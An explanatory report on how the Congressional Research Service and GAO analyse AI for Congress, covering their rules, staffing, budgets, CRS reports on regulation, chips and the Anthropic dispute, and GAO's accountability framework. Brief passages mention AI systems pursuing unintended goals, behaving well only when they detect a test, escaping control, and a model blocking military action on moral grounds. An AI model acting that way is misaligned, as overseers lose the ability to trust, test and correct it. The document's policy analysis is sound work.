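# The Congressional Research Service and the Government Accountability Office on Artificial Intelligence

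## The two agencies, their rules and their AI analysts

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) are nonpartisan agencies that study public policy for the United States Congress. CRS, part of the Library of Congress, does policy and legal research, and GAO audits federal programs. Both now do a good deal of work on artificial intelligence (AI) because members keep asking about it and federal agencies keep buying it. The two agencies can inform members and their aides who are preparing to draft a bill or question an official, but they cannot write or enforce rules for AI companies.

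Much of the recent work concerns foundation models, which are general-purpose AI models trained on large datasets. Frontier models are the most advanced foundation models at a given time.

### CRS: options without a recommendation

CRS began in 1914 as the Legislative Reference Service, which looked up facts for members of Congress. The Legislative Reorganization Act of 1970 renamed it and gave it policy specialists. By statute, CRS must advise any committee that asks, "without partisan bias" (FindLaw). The Librarian of Congress appoints the CRS director and must grant the service "complete research independence" (govinfo). The staff work only for Congress. Members of the public cannot put questions about a report to the analyst who wrote it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *About Site & FAQs*.

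Analysts answer questions from members, committees and aides by phone or email, in briefings or in written memoranda. According to *What is a CRS report?*, a page on EveryCRSReport.com, analysts write most reports on their own initiative, though a staffer's request can prompt one.

CRS reports are written for all of Congress and have been posted on a public website since a 2018 law (reproduced in CounselStack's notes to the statute). Memoranda for a particular member or committee are confidential. CRS staff may not discuss that work with other congressional offices or with outsiders, even after a member has released the document. Staff who discuss a released memorandum must neither confirm nor deny that CRS wrote it, a policy that the Federation of American Scientists (2015) criticized.

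CRS does much more confidential work than public work. In fiscal year 2024 it published about 1,000 new reports and updated 1,700, but it also wrote 2,500 confidential memoranda and answered 75,000 requests from congressional offices. These figures are from the agency's annual report, as cited in *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, a June 2026 essay in First Branch Forecast, a newsletter that argues for a stronger Congress. Someone who reads only CRS's public reports on AI therefore misses most of what it tells members.

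The Congressional Research Service (CRS) says its staff examine "all sides of an issue" and present the likely impact of the alternatives. It does not tell Congress which policy to choose. A report on AI, for example, may set out the arguments for licensing developers, for voluntary standards and for leaving the law alone.

This restraint goes further than the 1970 law seems to require. First Branch Forecast points out that Congress wanted specialists who could help it decide whether a proposal was advisable, and blames the change on later managers, who feared offending members. A 2004 memorandum told staff to be "neutral" when speaking in public. In 2012 CRS withdrew an economist's report on tax policy after some members disliked its findings, then reissued it with softer wording and the same conclusions. Kevin Kosar, a former analyst, recalls that for a time CRS told its authors not to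 end a report with a section called "conclusion". The president of the CRS staff union testified in 2019 that reviewers told some analysts to stick to what others had said.

These accounts come from former staff and a union at odds with management at the time, and CRS has since changed directors. But the habit they describe matters for AI. The published evidence conflicts on whether testing before release catches dangerous behavior, for example, and an aide with only an hour would struggle to weigh it alone.

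### GAO: findings, recommendations and follow-up

GAO works like an auditor. A study begins when a law or a committee report directs GAO to do it, when a committee's leaders request it, or when the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, starts one without being asked. Legal mandates and requests from committee leaders take priority, so a lone member's request may wait a long time. The team agrees on its questions with the people who want the study, collects documents, interviews people, and sometimes tests a system itself. The agencies under review can comment on a draft before GAO publishes the report.

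Unlike CRS, GAO can say that an agency has failed and recommend what the agency should do about it. GAO addresses each recommendation to a named official. The agency must report to Congress on its response within 180 days, and GAO lists the recommendation as open on its website until the agency acts or GAO closes it for another reason. If only Congress can fix the problem, GAO instead addresses a "matter for congressional consideration" to Congress.

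GAO's recommendations are not binding, but tracking them gives Congress a list of promises, with dates, to raise at the next hearing. On December 1, 2026, Sen. Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee that oversees GAO, praised the agency's objectivity but said that waste and fraud had grown because Congress had not acted on its recommendations (Bracken, 2026, *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland's nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*).

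GAO's technology assessments are closer to CRS reports. They explain a technology and its effects, and usually offer policy options without recommending any. A GAO study of AI can therefore end with recommendations to a department or a list of options for lawmakers, depending on the type of study.

### Who writes about AI

CRS has no AI division, and its research divisions share the subject. The best public guide to who covers what is the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a product list that CRS updated on November 20. It has about 75 entries in 12 categories, up from about 40 entries in the February 2025 version, the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Both lists are selective, so the growth is only a rough measure of effort. The most common type in the newer list, with 27 entries, is the In Focus, a short briefing paper that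 analysts often revise. Other types include full reports, short notes called Insights, Legal Sidebars by CRS attorneys, and videos.

Laurie Harris, an analyst in science and technology policy, is a named author of 11 of the entries, more than anyone else. Harris also coordinates the directory of CRS experts whom congressional offices can ask about AI. *Artificial intelligence* (Harris, 2024) is a public edition of that directory, but it had dropped out of the federal library program by February 2025. The bylines on the reports still show how CRS divides the subject.

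| CRS author | Field | Examples of topics |
|---|---|---|
| Laurie Harris | Regulation and generative AI | US and foreign approaches to regulation; the federal government and the AI company Anthropic |
| Kelley Sayler | Military AI | Autonomous weapons; the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
| Chris Jaikaran | Frontier models and federal systems | Executive Order 14409 on advanced AI; removing Chinese models from federal agencies |
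| Todd Kuiken | Biosecurity | AI in the biological sciences |
| Ling Zhu | Infrastructure | Data centers and cloud computing |
| Christopher Zirpoli | Intellectual property | Copyright and generative AI |
| Jay Sykes | Antitrust law | Cooperation between companies on AI safety |
| Elizabeth Weber Handwerker | Labor | Generative AI and jobs |

Taka Ariga, GAO's first chief data scientist, was the early public face of its AI work. Ariga held the post when GAO published its AI accountability framework, a set of practices and audit questions, in June 2021, and was still the contact on GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a summary of testimony to the Senate. Ariga left for the Office of Personnel Management in 2024. The contacts on GAO's 2025 reports on generative AI included Brian Bothwell and Candice Wright, directors in the Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team (STAA), and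 Kevin Walsh, a director for information technology and cybersecurity. Bothwell and Wright work on the technology and its effects, while Walsh's team audits how agencies manage their computer systems, increasingly including AI.

### The Office of Technology Assessment and the question of capacity

Congress once had a separate agency for this sort of work, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. Over 23 years, OTA's scientists and outside advisers produced about 750 studies under a bipartisan congressional board. The Republicans who won the House in 1994 had promised a smaller government and began with the legislative branch. They stopped funding OTA in 1995. According to First Branch Forecast, they also cut the staffs of CRS and GAO by more than 20% each.

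GAO took on part of the role of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), starting with a trial technology assessment in 2002. In January 2019, after appropriators pressed for a more prominent science office, GAO set up its Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA) team, which writes the technology assessments and also audits federal science programs.

Critics think this has not filled the gap. Aubrey Wilson, a former House committee aide now at the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told House appropriators in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch’s Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the agencies supporting Congress lack the innovation offices and dedicated money that executive agencies have, and are falling further behind. Wilson asked for $1 million for a new House office to train staff in using AI, and another $650,000 for eight support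 bodies to try out AI tools. CRS would get $100,000 of the $650,000, and GAO would get none because it already has an Innovation Lab.

Wilson's complaint is mostly about whether Congress can use AI. OTA's admirers worry more about whether Congress employs enough people who can judge technical claims from companies and agencies, a concern that a training office would do little to address.

The usual reply is that Congress already has the experts and should make better use of them. The National Academy of Public Administration made roughly the same argument in a 2019 review for Congress, which favored building up CRS and GAO over reviving OTA. It also suggested a single office where staffers could bring any science question. STAA and the longer list of CRS papers support this view, but the list doesn't show whether aides read the papers. First Branch Forecast argues that hurried staffers do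 not search one agency's website after another, and that CRS has little good evidence on what they find useful.

CRS must summarize bills and has a backlog of thousands. Kosar cites 9,652 summaries in the agency's 2022 report and about 6,500 in fiscal 2024, though the number of bills also varies. Over two years, CRS tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that Karen Donfried, the director, told a House hearing in June 2026 that fewer than 3% of the results met the agency's standards for accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. When a member asked how AI might help offices answer constituents, Donfried advised them to "go to CRS first", according to the Committee on House Administration's *Top Takeaways from Full Committee Hearing*.

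The 3% figure is weak evidence of what AI can do now. Developers replace their models every few months, so a two-year trial inevitably includes outdated ones, and a draft that isn't good enough to publish may still save an analyst time. Wilson had similarly argued in March that an agency that insists on perfect accuracy will buy an expensive system and leave it unused. CRS seems to be moving toward a more modest use. It is looking at software that would identify bills heading for a floor vote so that analysts can summarize those first, and it plans to test commercial products, including ChatGPT and Claude, in fiscal 2027.

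### Leadership, money and independence

Both agencies depend on the yearly legislative branch appropriations bill, which the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026) describes. GAO asked for $860 million for fiscal 2027, 5.9% more than the year before, according to MeriTalk. That implies about $812 million for 2026, a year for which House appropriators had first proposed cutting GAO's budget roughly in half. CRS has its own line in the Library's budget. Donfried wants another $1.6 million a year to hire five data scientists and AI developers and to pay for a more specialized model that can handle confidential material. The Library wants $5.4 million for a central AI platform that would serve both CRS and its own collections, according to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026). Confidentiality explains much of the cost,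 because an analyst cannot paste a senator's private question into a public chatbot.

Donfried, a former State Department official, began a ten-year term in September 2024. The uncertainty at CRS is over the Librarian of Congress, who picks the CRS director. President Trump dismissed the Librarian, Carla Hayden, in May 2025, and Robert Newlen, a CRS veteran, has been acting Librarian since. In June 2026 the House passed a bill to give Congress the power to appoint the Librarian, as reported in Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026).

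GAO's position is more precarious. Comptroller General Gene Dodaro finished a 15-year term in December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, who has worked at GAO for more than three decades, has been acting head since. On November 16, 2026, Trump nominated Eric Ueland, deputy director for management at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). A 1980 law provides for a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties to recommend at least three candidates. Krawzak (2026) reported in *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* that Republican leaders skipped the commission. Paul defended this by saying that the parties had just sent in separate lists the last time. They had, but only after the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates over two years.

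The administration's quarrel with GAO is mainly about money. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration broke the law by withholding funds that Congress had approved, and the Comptroller General can sue over it (Rosenberg, 2026, *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role*). OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan" (Krawzak, 2026, *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*) and has said that it should not exist. Ueland, the nominee to head GAO, told senators that he was no "plant" and had barely discussed the job with Vought (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.'*).

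The committee approved Ueland 8 to 7 along party lines on December 1. *Trump’s GAO pick advanced by committee* (Heckman, 2026) reports that Sen. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican, has kept the nomination out of the Senate's planned group vote on other nominees. Republicans have until January, when Democrats take control of Congress, to find the votes.

Ueland comes from OMB, which is awkward for GAO's AI work. OMB writes the government-wide rules on how agencies buy and use AI, and GAO checks agencies against those rules and sometimes criticizes OMB itself. A new Comptroller General could not cancel a study that the law requires, but would decide which studies GAO starts on its own initiative and how many people work on each. In an open letter, 540 former GAO employees warned that career staff might go on doing rigorous work "while losing the credibility that makes it useful to Congress".

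## What CRS reports say about AI and how they treat safety

Laurie Harris's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* is a good example of how the Congressional Research Service (CRS) builds a report. CRS published it in June 2025 as report R48555 and still listed it among its AI papers in November 2026. In 27 pages, Harris covers definitions, the arguments over regulation, existing laws, other governments' approaches and Congress's options.

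### From definitions to options

Harris starts with definitions because they determine what a law covers. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, refers instead to "explicit or implicit objectives" and adds content to the list of outputs. Harris links this addition to the rise of generative AI but does not discuss the word "implicit", which may matter more. A system trained on examples can pick up a goal that nobody wrote down, and a lawyer could argue that the 2020 definition does not cover such a system.

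Members have introduced hundreds of bills that mention artificial intelligence since the 115th Congress, which began in 2017. By May 2025, Congress had enacted fewer than 30 of them, nearly half as provisions in spending or defense laws. The contents of these laws are better evidence of how Congress has treated AI than their small number, because most bills on any subject fail. Many fund research or set rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and none gives an agency broad power to regulate it. The states have been more active. By late April 2025, at least 48 of them had together taken up more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

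According to Harris, supporters of broad federal regulation want protection from systems that behave dangerously or discriminate, and expect clear rules to increase public trust. Opponents say existing law can deal with these risks and that new rules would burden small companies and slow the United States in its competition with China. Harris also includes analysts who don't see regulation and innovation as a choice between two options and prefer narrower rules.

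Those rules could apply to the technology itself, to its uses across the economy, or to its uses in one sector, such as finance. President Biden's 2023 executive order took the first approach by requiring companies to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, reportedly more than had been used for any model at the time. By May 2025 one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed that level, according to an analysis that Harris cites, but President Trump had already revoked the order. Harris notes that rules on the technology itself can be well targeted but may quickly become outdated.

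The foreign comparisons give Congress some working examples of AI regulation. Britain leaves AI to its existing regulators. The European Union's AI Act bans some uses, such as social scoring, and sets stricter requirements for riskier systems. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risks" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. China has separate rules for deepfakes and for public generative AI services, though the state's large role in Chinese companies makes the comparison with the United States harder.

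The options at the end range from leaving the law unchanged to requiring outside audits. Harris cites the Federal Trade Commission's case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid, which agreed not to use facial recognition for five years, as an example of what existing powers can do. Harris also cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's 2023 proposal to the Senate for an agency to license the most capable systems, and the objection that licensing would keep out startups and open-source developers.

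### Foundation models and advanced chips

Harris's In Focus on generative AI explains the technology itself. It is listed as IF12426 in CRS's November 2026 list, but a December 5 notice from Targeted News Service gives the number IF13067 for a paper by Harris with the same title, so searching by title is safer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* explains that foundation models interest regulators because many products can depend on one model, and a security flaw in the model can spread to all of them. The first version (2023) also introduced the term "capability overhang", which Harris defined as hidden capabilities that developers and users did not anticipate but that emerge as models grow larger. The 2025 version instead uses the term "emergent abilities", with nearly the same definition.

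The new term fits better. An overhang usually means an ability that a finished model already has but nobody has yet drawn out, perhaps for lack of the right instructions or tools. An emergent ability is one that small models lack and larger ones have. A threshold based on computing power might flag a large model before it gains a new ability, but to find an overhang, someone has to keep testing the model after its release.

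R48555 leaves out chips and export controls, which the Congressional Research Service covers in *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), updated that September. That report describes how Nvidia designed new chips for China as the Commerce Department restricted its existing ones. In October 2022 the department restricted Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. Nvidia then made versions for China that passed data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used one of them for its language model. When the department restricted those versions too, Nvidia designed the H20. In August 2025 the Trump administration approved H20 sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds.

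A bigger deal followed in December 2025, which covered Nvidia's more powerful H200 chip and required a 25% payment. CRS attorneys examined it in *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips arrive from Taiwan for a required security review before going on to China. Federal law forbids charging a fee in connection with an export license, and the Constitution forbids taxing exports. The administration's best defense, according to the attorneys, is that the tariff might also fall on some chips that stay in the United States and would not apply to chips made there. But they note that the exemptions for domestic use are so broad that the tariff may apply only to chips bound for China.

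The attorneys' most useful point for Congress is that a chipmaker has little reason to sue, because if it won in court it might lose its license to sell. They conclude that unless someone else with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the president has this power.

### Keeping up with the Anthropic dispute

The government's dispute with Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, tested how quickly the Congressional Research Service (CRS) can update a paper. CRS's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) recounts that the company had asked the Pentagon to agree not to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued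 in two courts.

A second conflict began in June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep its models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, three days after their release. The order was a letter to one company and covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) by the law firm Mayer Brown. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls on June 30, after 18 days, leaving what Bove (2026) called "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

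CRS issued a version of its In Focus on the dispute, IF13217, on May 5. The July 31 revision, which MeriTalk summarized, included the June controls, and the October 14 revision covered a September 25 court ruling.

| Subject | May 5 version | October 14 version |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Too early to include them | Describes both the controls and their removal |
| California lawsuit | Judge temporarily blocked the designation and Trump's order | Judge struck down one designation for good |
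| Washington, DC, lawsuit | Court refused to suspend a second designation | Court upheld it, so the Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems |
| Anthropic's annualized revenue | Over $30 billion | Over $47 billion |
| Limits of current models | Cites a 2025 index on trouble with complex reasoning | Drops that point and mentions safety risks |
| Possible legislation on sensitive uses | Would clarify "privacy and security" | Would clarify "safety and security" |

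The October version also corrected the date of a British government report on frontier models, which the May version had put a year too early. A gap of a few weeks is respectable for a public paper that has to go through review, but a member of Congress who has to respond to an order that lasts 18 days would do better to phone an analyst.

Even the latest version, by Harris and colleagues, leaves out a useful account of how the June controls began. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, had said the controls did not go through an interagency review and did not need one. Harris and colleagues do mention a complaint that the process for lifting the controls was opaque.

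R48555 is more out of date. Its text dates from June 2025, before the dispute and before the executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, so an aide who starts there also has to read the newer short papers to be up to date.

### Safety, security and what is missing

CRS discusses AI safety only briefly in its general report and in scattered passages across its specialized ones. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025, R48555), Harris writes that making AI systems "align with human goals and values" remains an unsolved technical challenge, whatever approach Congress takes, and that research on it continues. The discussion is one sentence long, and its footnote cites a World Economic Forum article instead of technical research. Harris doesn't explain how a system might come to pursue the wrong goal or how developers test for it.

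Harris addresses the worst outcomes by quoting a 2024 Stanford report, which warned that governments that wait for complete information may act too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk". Harris attributes this view to the report and does not comment on it.

*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service In Focus by Chris Jaikaran and colleagues, deals more directly with the government's priorities. It covers Executive Order 14409, in which Trump asks companies, which may refuse, to let the government examine new frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Officials are to decide which models qualify by testing their ability to carry out or defend against cyberattacks.

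Jaikaran and colleagues see the order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building in alignment with human values, to AI security, such as protecting AI from cyberattacks. The contrast is helpful but a little too simple, because the order also addresses what an attacker could do with a powerful model, which is a different problem from protecting the model itself. Testing a model's hacking skill would not show whether it follows its users' intentions, and an aide who reads the report could overestimate what the new testing covers.

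Jaikaran and colleagues identify several weaknesses in the order. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and the review could be too short to find the risks. The order also doesn't define the models it covers and provides no new money. They suggest that Congress consider how the government's action against Anthropic might affect companies' cooperation. Commerce imposed its mandatory controls ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order.

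The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), by Todd Kuiken, is the most current of the group. Its November 16 revision includes a November 5 White House policy on screening orders for synthetic DNA. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence. Kuiken points out that these duties fall on the suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI model developers. The wording about using AI with biological design tools to help design drugs also became firmer, changing from "could be used" in July to "is being used" in November.

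Kelley Sayler's April Insight on autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026) covers the Pentagon's side of the Anthropic dispute. Sayler notes that the Pentagon has not fully disclosed how it uses the companies' models, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the models are reliable enough.

Jay Sykes's Legal Sidebar, LSB11485, covers antitrust law and cooperation on safety. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, rival developers may avoid working together on safety because they fear an antitrust investigation. An agreement to pause development would be especially risky, according to another Lawfare article, because a court could treat it as an illegal deal to limit output. AIP's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026) describes a Senate bill, introduced in July, that is meant to settle how antitrust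 law applies to sharing information about the risks of frontier models.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, gets very little attention in these reports. No title on the Congressional Research Service list from November mentions loss of control, superintelligence or alignment. Kuiken's biosecurity paper uses the phrase "loss of control" twice, without defining it, in lists of the risks that OpenAI and Anthropic address in their own frameworks. The October paper on Anthropic and the July paper on the executive order do not use the phrase, and none of the three papers mentions superintelligence.

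Members of Congress have been less reserved. The Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026) reports that discussion at a House subcommittee roundtable in April turned "toward the existential" as members described their fears. Rep. John McGuire had a different worry about control, that a model might block lethal military action on moral grounds. CRS may well have answered questions like these in confidence, but the list includes no public CRS paper on how an AI system could escape control and how strong the evidence for that is.

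### Does neutrality hide the evidence?

CRS's use of "proponents assert" and "opponents assert" can make a well-supported claim look no better than a guess. In R48555, for example, Harris reports the concern that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI, and illustrates it with a Stanford finding that China is closing the gap in model performance. The finding shows that the gap is narrowing but not whether regulation is responsible, and by Harris's own account Congress had passed no broad AI regulation. Harris gives no measurement for the opposing claim that regulation would increase public trust.

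Kuiken's biosecurity paper has a similar gap. It says that AI can increase a person's biological knowledge or skills, and that AI-generated designs may not work. But it gives no results from experiments comparing people with and without a model's help, evidence a member of Congress would need to decide how worried to be.

There are still good reasons for CRS's restraint. Deciding how much risk to accept for faster progress is a political choice, and members of both parties need to be able to trust the same analysts. Judgments about AI also go out of date quickly. The May paper on Anthropic cited a 2025 report for the claim that models struggled with complex reasoning, and five months later the claim was gone. If CRS had based a policy recommendation on that claim, it would have had to withdraw the recommendation too.

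But this is an argument against recommending policies, and CRS can, and sometimes does, weigh evidence without making recommendations. The chips report mentions the argument that export controls push China to make its own chips, then notes that Chinese policy already seeks self-reliance. It also dates China's plan for a leading chip industry to 2014, four years before the US began tightening controls. These facts show readers that the argument is weaker than it sounds, without CRS taking a side on whether to sell the chips.

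CRS's attorneys seem to find it easier to assess claims than its policy analysts do. Attorneys can compare an argument with a statute or a Supreme Court decision, while research on AI risk is newer and much of it comes from the companies themselves. Policy analysts may also be cautious because of what happened to the 2012 tax report. The October paper on Anthropic shows that they can still assess claims briefly. Harris and colleagues report the company's claim that the government is "harming Anthropic irreparably", but they also compare the company's Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million, with its annualized revenue of more than $47 billion. On safety, they cite tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that safeguards were improving but that every system it tested had vulnerabilities.

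## GAO's accountability framework, technology assessments and testing

GAO can check some claims about AI more directly than CRS can, because its auditors examine federal agencies' records and sometimes test systems themselves. Its main guide for this work is its AI accountability framework, *An Accountability Framework for Federal Agencies and Other Entities* (2021). Auditors use the framework to examine a system, and managers can use it to learn beforehand what an auditor will ask.

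### How GAO wrote the framework

GAO worked on the framework from February 2020 to June 2021. Its staff held 34 interviews and reviewed 68 publications. On September 9 and 10, 2020, the Comptroller General brought together 23 experts from 20 organizations, including federal and state auditors, companies, universities and nonprofits. Governments and companies had already published many principles for AI, such as fairness and transparency, and the experts discussed how an auditor could tell whether organizations were following these principles.

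GAO included a practice only if at least two independent sources described it as important for putting an AI system into use. It also compared the practices with its existing standards for auditing and internal control, and sent a draft to everyone who had attended the forum, so some of the people who suggested practices also helped to validate them. The two-source rule excludes ideas that only one expert supports, but experts can agree on a practice that nobody has shown to prevent errors.

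The result is 31 practices under four principles.

| Principle | Practices | What an agency should do |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 9 | Set goals, assign responsibility, plan for risks and tell outsiders about the system's limits |
| Data | 8 | Record where the data came from and check that they are reliable, representative and secure |
| Performance | 9 | Choose measures of success, test the parts and the whole, look for bias and arrange human supervision |
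| Monitoring | 5 | Keep checking the system after launch, correct problems and decide when to expand or retire it |

Each practice comes with questions to consider and steps for an auditor. The steps nearly always have the auditor collect and review documents and interview the people involved. A few also have the auditor analyze the data or run the model.

### A worked case: flagging benefit claims for fraud

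Suppose an agency uses a model to score benefit claims for signs of fraud, and its staff investigate the claims with the highest scores. The agency and the numbers below are hypothetical, but the questions and audit steps come from the framework. The setting is fairly realistic. In *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, told a House subcommittee about the opportunities and challenges of adopting AI for veterans' disability benefits.

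Under governance, the auditor asks how far the agency has defined its tolerance for risk. The model can miss a fraudulent claim or flag an honest one. If the agency lowers the score that triggers an investigation, it will catch more fraud but also investigate more honest people. The auditor reviews the risk management plan to see how the agency identifies and reduces risks. A plan that covers only the money lost to fraud and ignores honest claimants who wait months for a payment would clearly be inadequate.

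For the data principle, the auditor asks how well the training data represent the people the system serves, and runs a statistical analysis on samples of the data. If investigators had focused on claims from a few cities, the records would show more proven fraud there. The model could then learn where investigators had looked, which may differ from where fraud happens. GAO describes a similar mistake in health care, where developers used past spending as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients tended to spend less than White patients with the same needs, so the model gave them lower risk scores and too few qualified for extra care.

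To assess performance, the auditor asks whether the agency's chosen measures are accurate and useful, and runs test cases through the model to find out. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 claims are fraudulent. The model flags 900 of those, along with 5% of the 99,000 honest claims, or 4,950. It is right about 95% of the time, but a model that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Precision, the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent, is more useful here. It is 900 out of 5,850, or about 15%, so roughly five in six of the people under investigation have done nothing wrong.

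Monitoring matters because a model can get worse even if no one changes it. Applicants may start to differ from the people in the training data, which GAO calls data drift. In model drift, a feature that used to indicate fraud may stop doing so, perhaps because criminals have learned how they are detected. The auditor asks whether the agency has set an acceptable range for both kinds of drift, then reviews its monitoring plan and statistical tests to judge whether that range suits the risks. If the agency had promised to retrain the model whenever precision fell below 12%, the auditor could check whether it had done so.

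The framework does not set an acceptable level of performance, because GAO considers that specific to each use. In the fraud case, an auditor could report that the agency never decided how many honest people it was willing to investigate, but could not cite a limit from the framework. Leaving the level open is reasonable for a guide that covers everything from medical tools to military systems, but an agency could set itself a low standard, document it well and meet it.

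An audit of this kind is therefore better evidence about the agency than about the model. It can show whether anyone is responsible for the system and has the staff to do the job. GAO examined this sort of problem at the Defense Department in October 2026. For a frontier model, an audit could show whether an agency tested the product before relying on it, but not whether the developer had trained the model safely.

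### Models and agents bought from companies

GAO anticipated that agencies would buy AI. Its framework says contracts should give an agency enough access to a vendor's data, models and parameters for oversight and auditing. Forum participants also wanted outside assessors to receive a copy of the model or its code. A vendor building a custom fraud model might accept those terms. But a frontier model developer that sells access over the internet has strong commercial and security reasons to refuse them, and a single benefits office has little bargaining power.

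Without that access, an agency can't apply much of the data principle. Five of the principle's eight practices concern the data used to develop a model, and an agency that rents a general-purpose model usually can't trace or sample those data. It can still apply the other three, which cover the data it uses when operating the system, including its claimants' private records.

The performance practices have a different problem, since they compare a system with its intended purpose and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Staff might use the same product to summarize medical records, draft letters and write software. Each use needs its own test, because a model that drafts letters well may still invent a diagnosis when it summarizes a medical record. The vendor may also replace the model with a new version, so an agency that tested it only once could be relying on results for a version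 it no longer uses.

Supervision matters more for agents, which are AI systems that take actions on their own, and GAO's framework addresses it fairly well. GAO distinguishes systems that only advise a person, systems that a person watches and can override, and systems that act with no possibility of override. It also tells auditors to collect assessments of how the workload is divided between people and the system, which would help reveal when an agent's nominal supervisor has no time to review what it does.

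None of the 31 practices specifically addresses whether a system might pursue a goal its developers did not intend, or behave well only when it detects a test. The closest practice, on robustness, includes a question about whether the agency has tried to make the system fail. One forum participant warned that testing methods might not give enough confidence to support strong requirements for trustworthiness. The participant suggested that an agency in that position could rely less on AI, supervise it closely or redesign the system so that it is easier to test. The first two suggestions are still good advice for an agency using a frontier model, but redesigning the model is mostly up to its developer.

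GAO has only partly answered whether its framework fits generative AI. The formal literature search for the framework ended in the summer of 2020, more than two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2025, GAO listed the framework as one tool the government could encourage people to use for generative AI, but cautioned that existing frameworks might not cover the effects of new developments. It added that testing by developers and reviews by outsiders might be inadequate, expensive and slow. On its AI web page, GAO says that federal oversight "needs to evolve" as agencies use more generative AI, then directs readers to the 2021 principles.

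GAO's more recent *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) deals with how agencies buy AI. It says agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, and it calls on them to collect lessons from past purchases and apply them to new ones. An agency that had won useful access terms from a vendor could share them with others. But the accountability framework says that some practices will not apply to every system, and an agency that can't see a model's training data has to work out what to do instead.

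### How GAO assesses a technology

A technology assessment covers a whole field, so GAO can study companies' products even if no federal agency uses them. For its study of AI and cybersecurity, published on November 20, 2026, GAO reviewed literature and agency documents, interviewed people in government, universities and industry, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. It drew up policy goals from those discussions and from laws, executive orders, national strategies and its own list of high-risk government programs. It then identified options for each goal and described their possible benefits and drawbacks.

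GAO addresses the options in its technology assessments to "policymakers", a term it uses for Congress, federal agencies, companies and standards bodies. This makes the assessments useful to many readers but can leave unclear who should act. Unlike GAO's recommendations, the options don't require a response.

### Generative AI's effects on people and the environment

Senators Ed Markey and Gary Peters, both Democrats, asked GAO to assess the potential harms of generative AI and how to reduce them, according to Markey's office (2025). The work ran from November 2023 to April 2025, according to EPTA, a network of parliamentary technology assessment bodies. GAO published the result as *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (2025).

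GAO had to rely mostly on other people's estimates of environmental effects, which were patchy. Most covered the electricity needed to train a model and the carbon emissions from generating that electricity, while few covered water use. Training is only part of a popular model's electricity use, because the model also uses electricity each time someone asks it a question. GAO cites International Energy Agency figures showing that all US data centers used about 4% of the country's electricity in 2022 and could use 6% in 2026. GAO could not tell how much of that was for generative AI.

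GAO highlights five risks and challenges for people and society. The one closest to AI safety is unsafe systems, whose output could be inaccurate or undesirable, or could help someone do harm. GAO also says generative AI could replace workers, spread false information and threaten national security. Its discussion of safety is mainly about what a model tells people, which was a natural emphasis when the study began in 2023. This emphasis fits agents less well, because an agent can do damage through its actions alone.

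The main obstacle was that developers generally did not report details of their energy and water use and withheld some key technical information. GAO found that this, together with the speed of change, made it difficult to say anything definitive about the risks. GAO did not establish that the risks were severe, but this is better read as a warning than as reassurance, because outsiders lacked the information to establish much either way.

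One option was to encourage, but not require, developers to provide details of their models, the infrastructure behind them, and their energy and water use. GAO noted that companies might regard this information as proprietary, and that generative AI's energy and water use could be hard to separate from that of other computing. The other options included more efficient models, shared standards, and keeping current policy.

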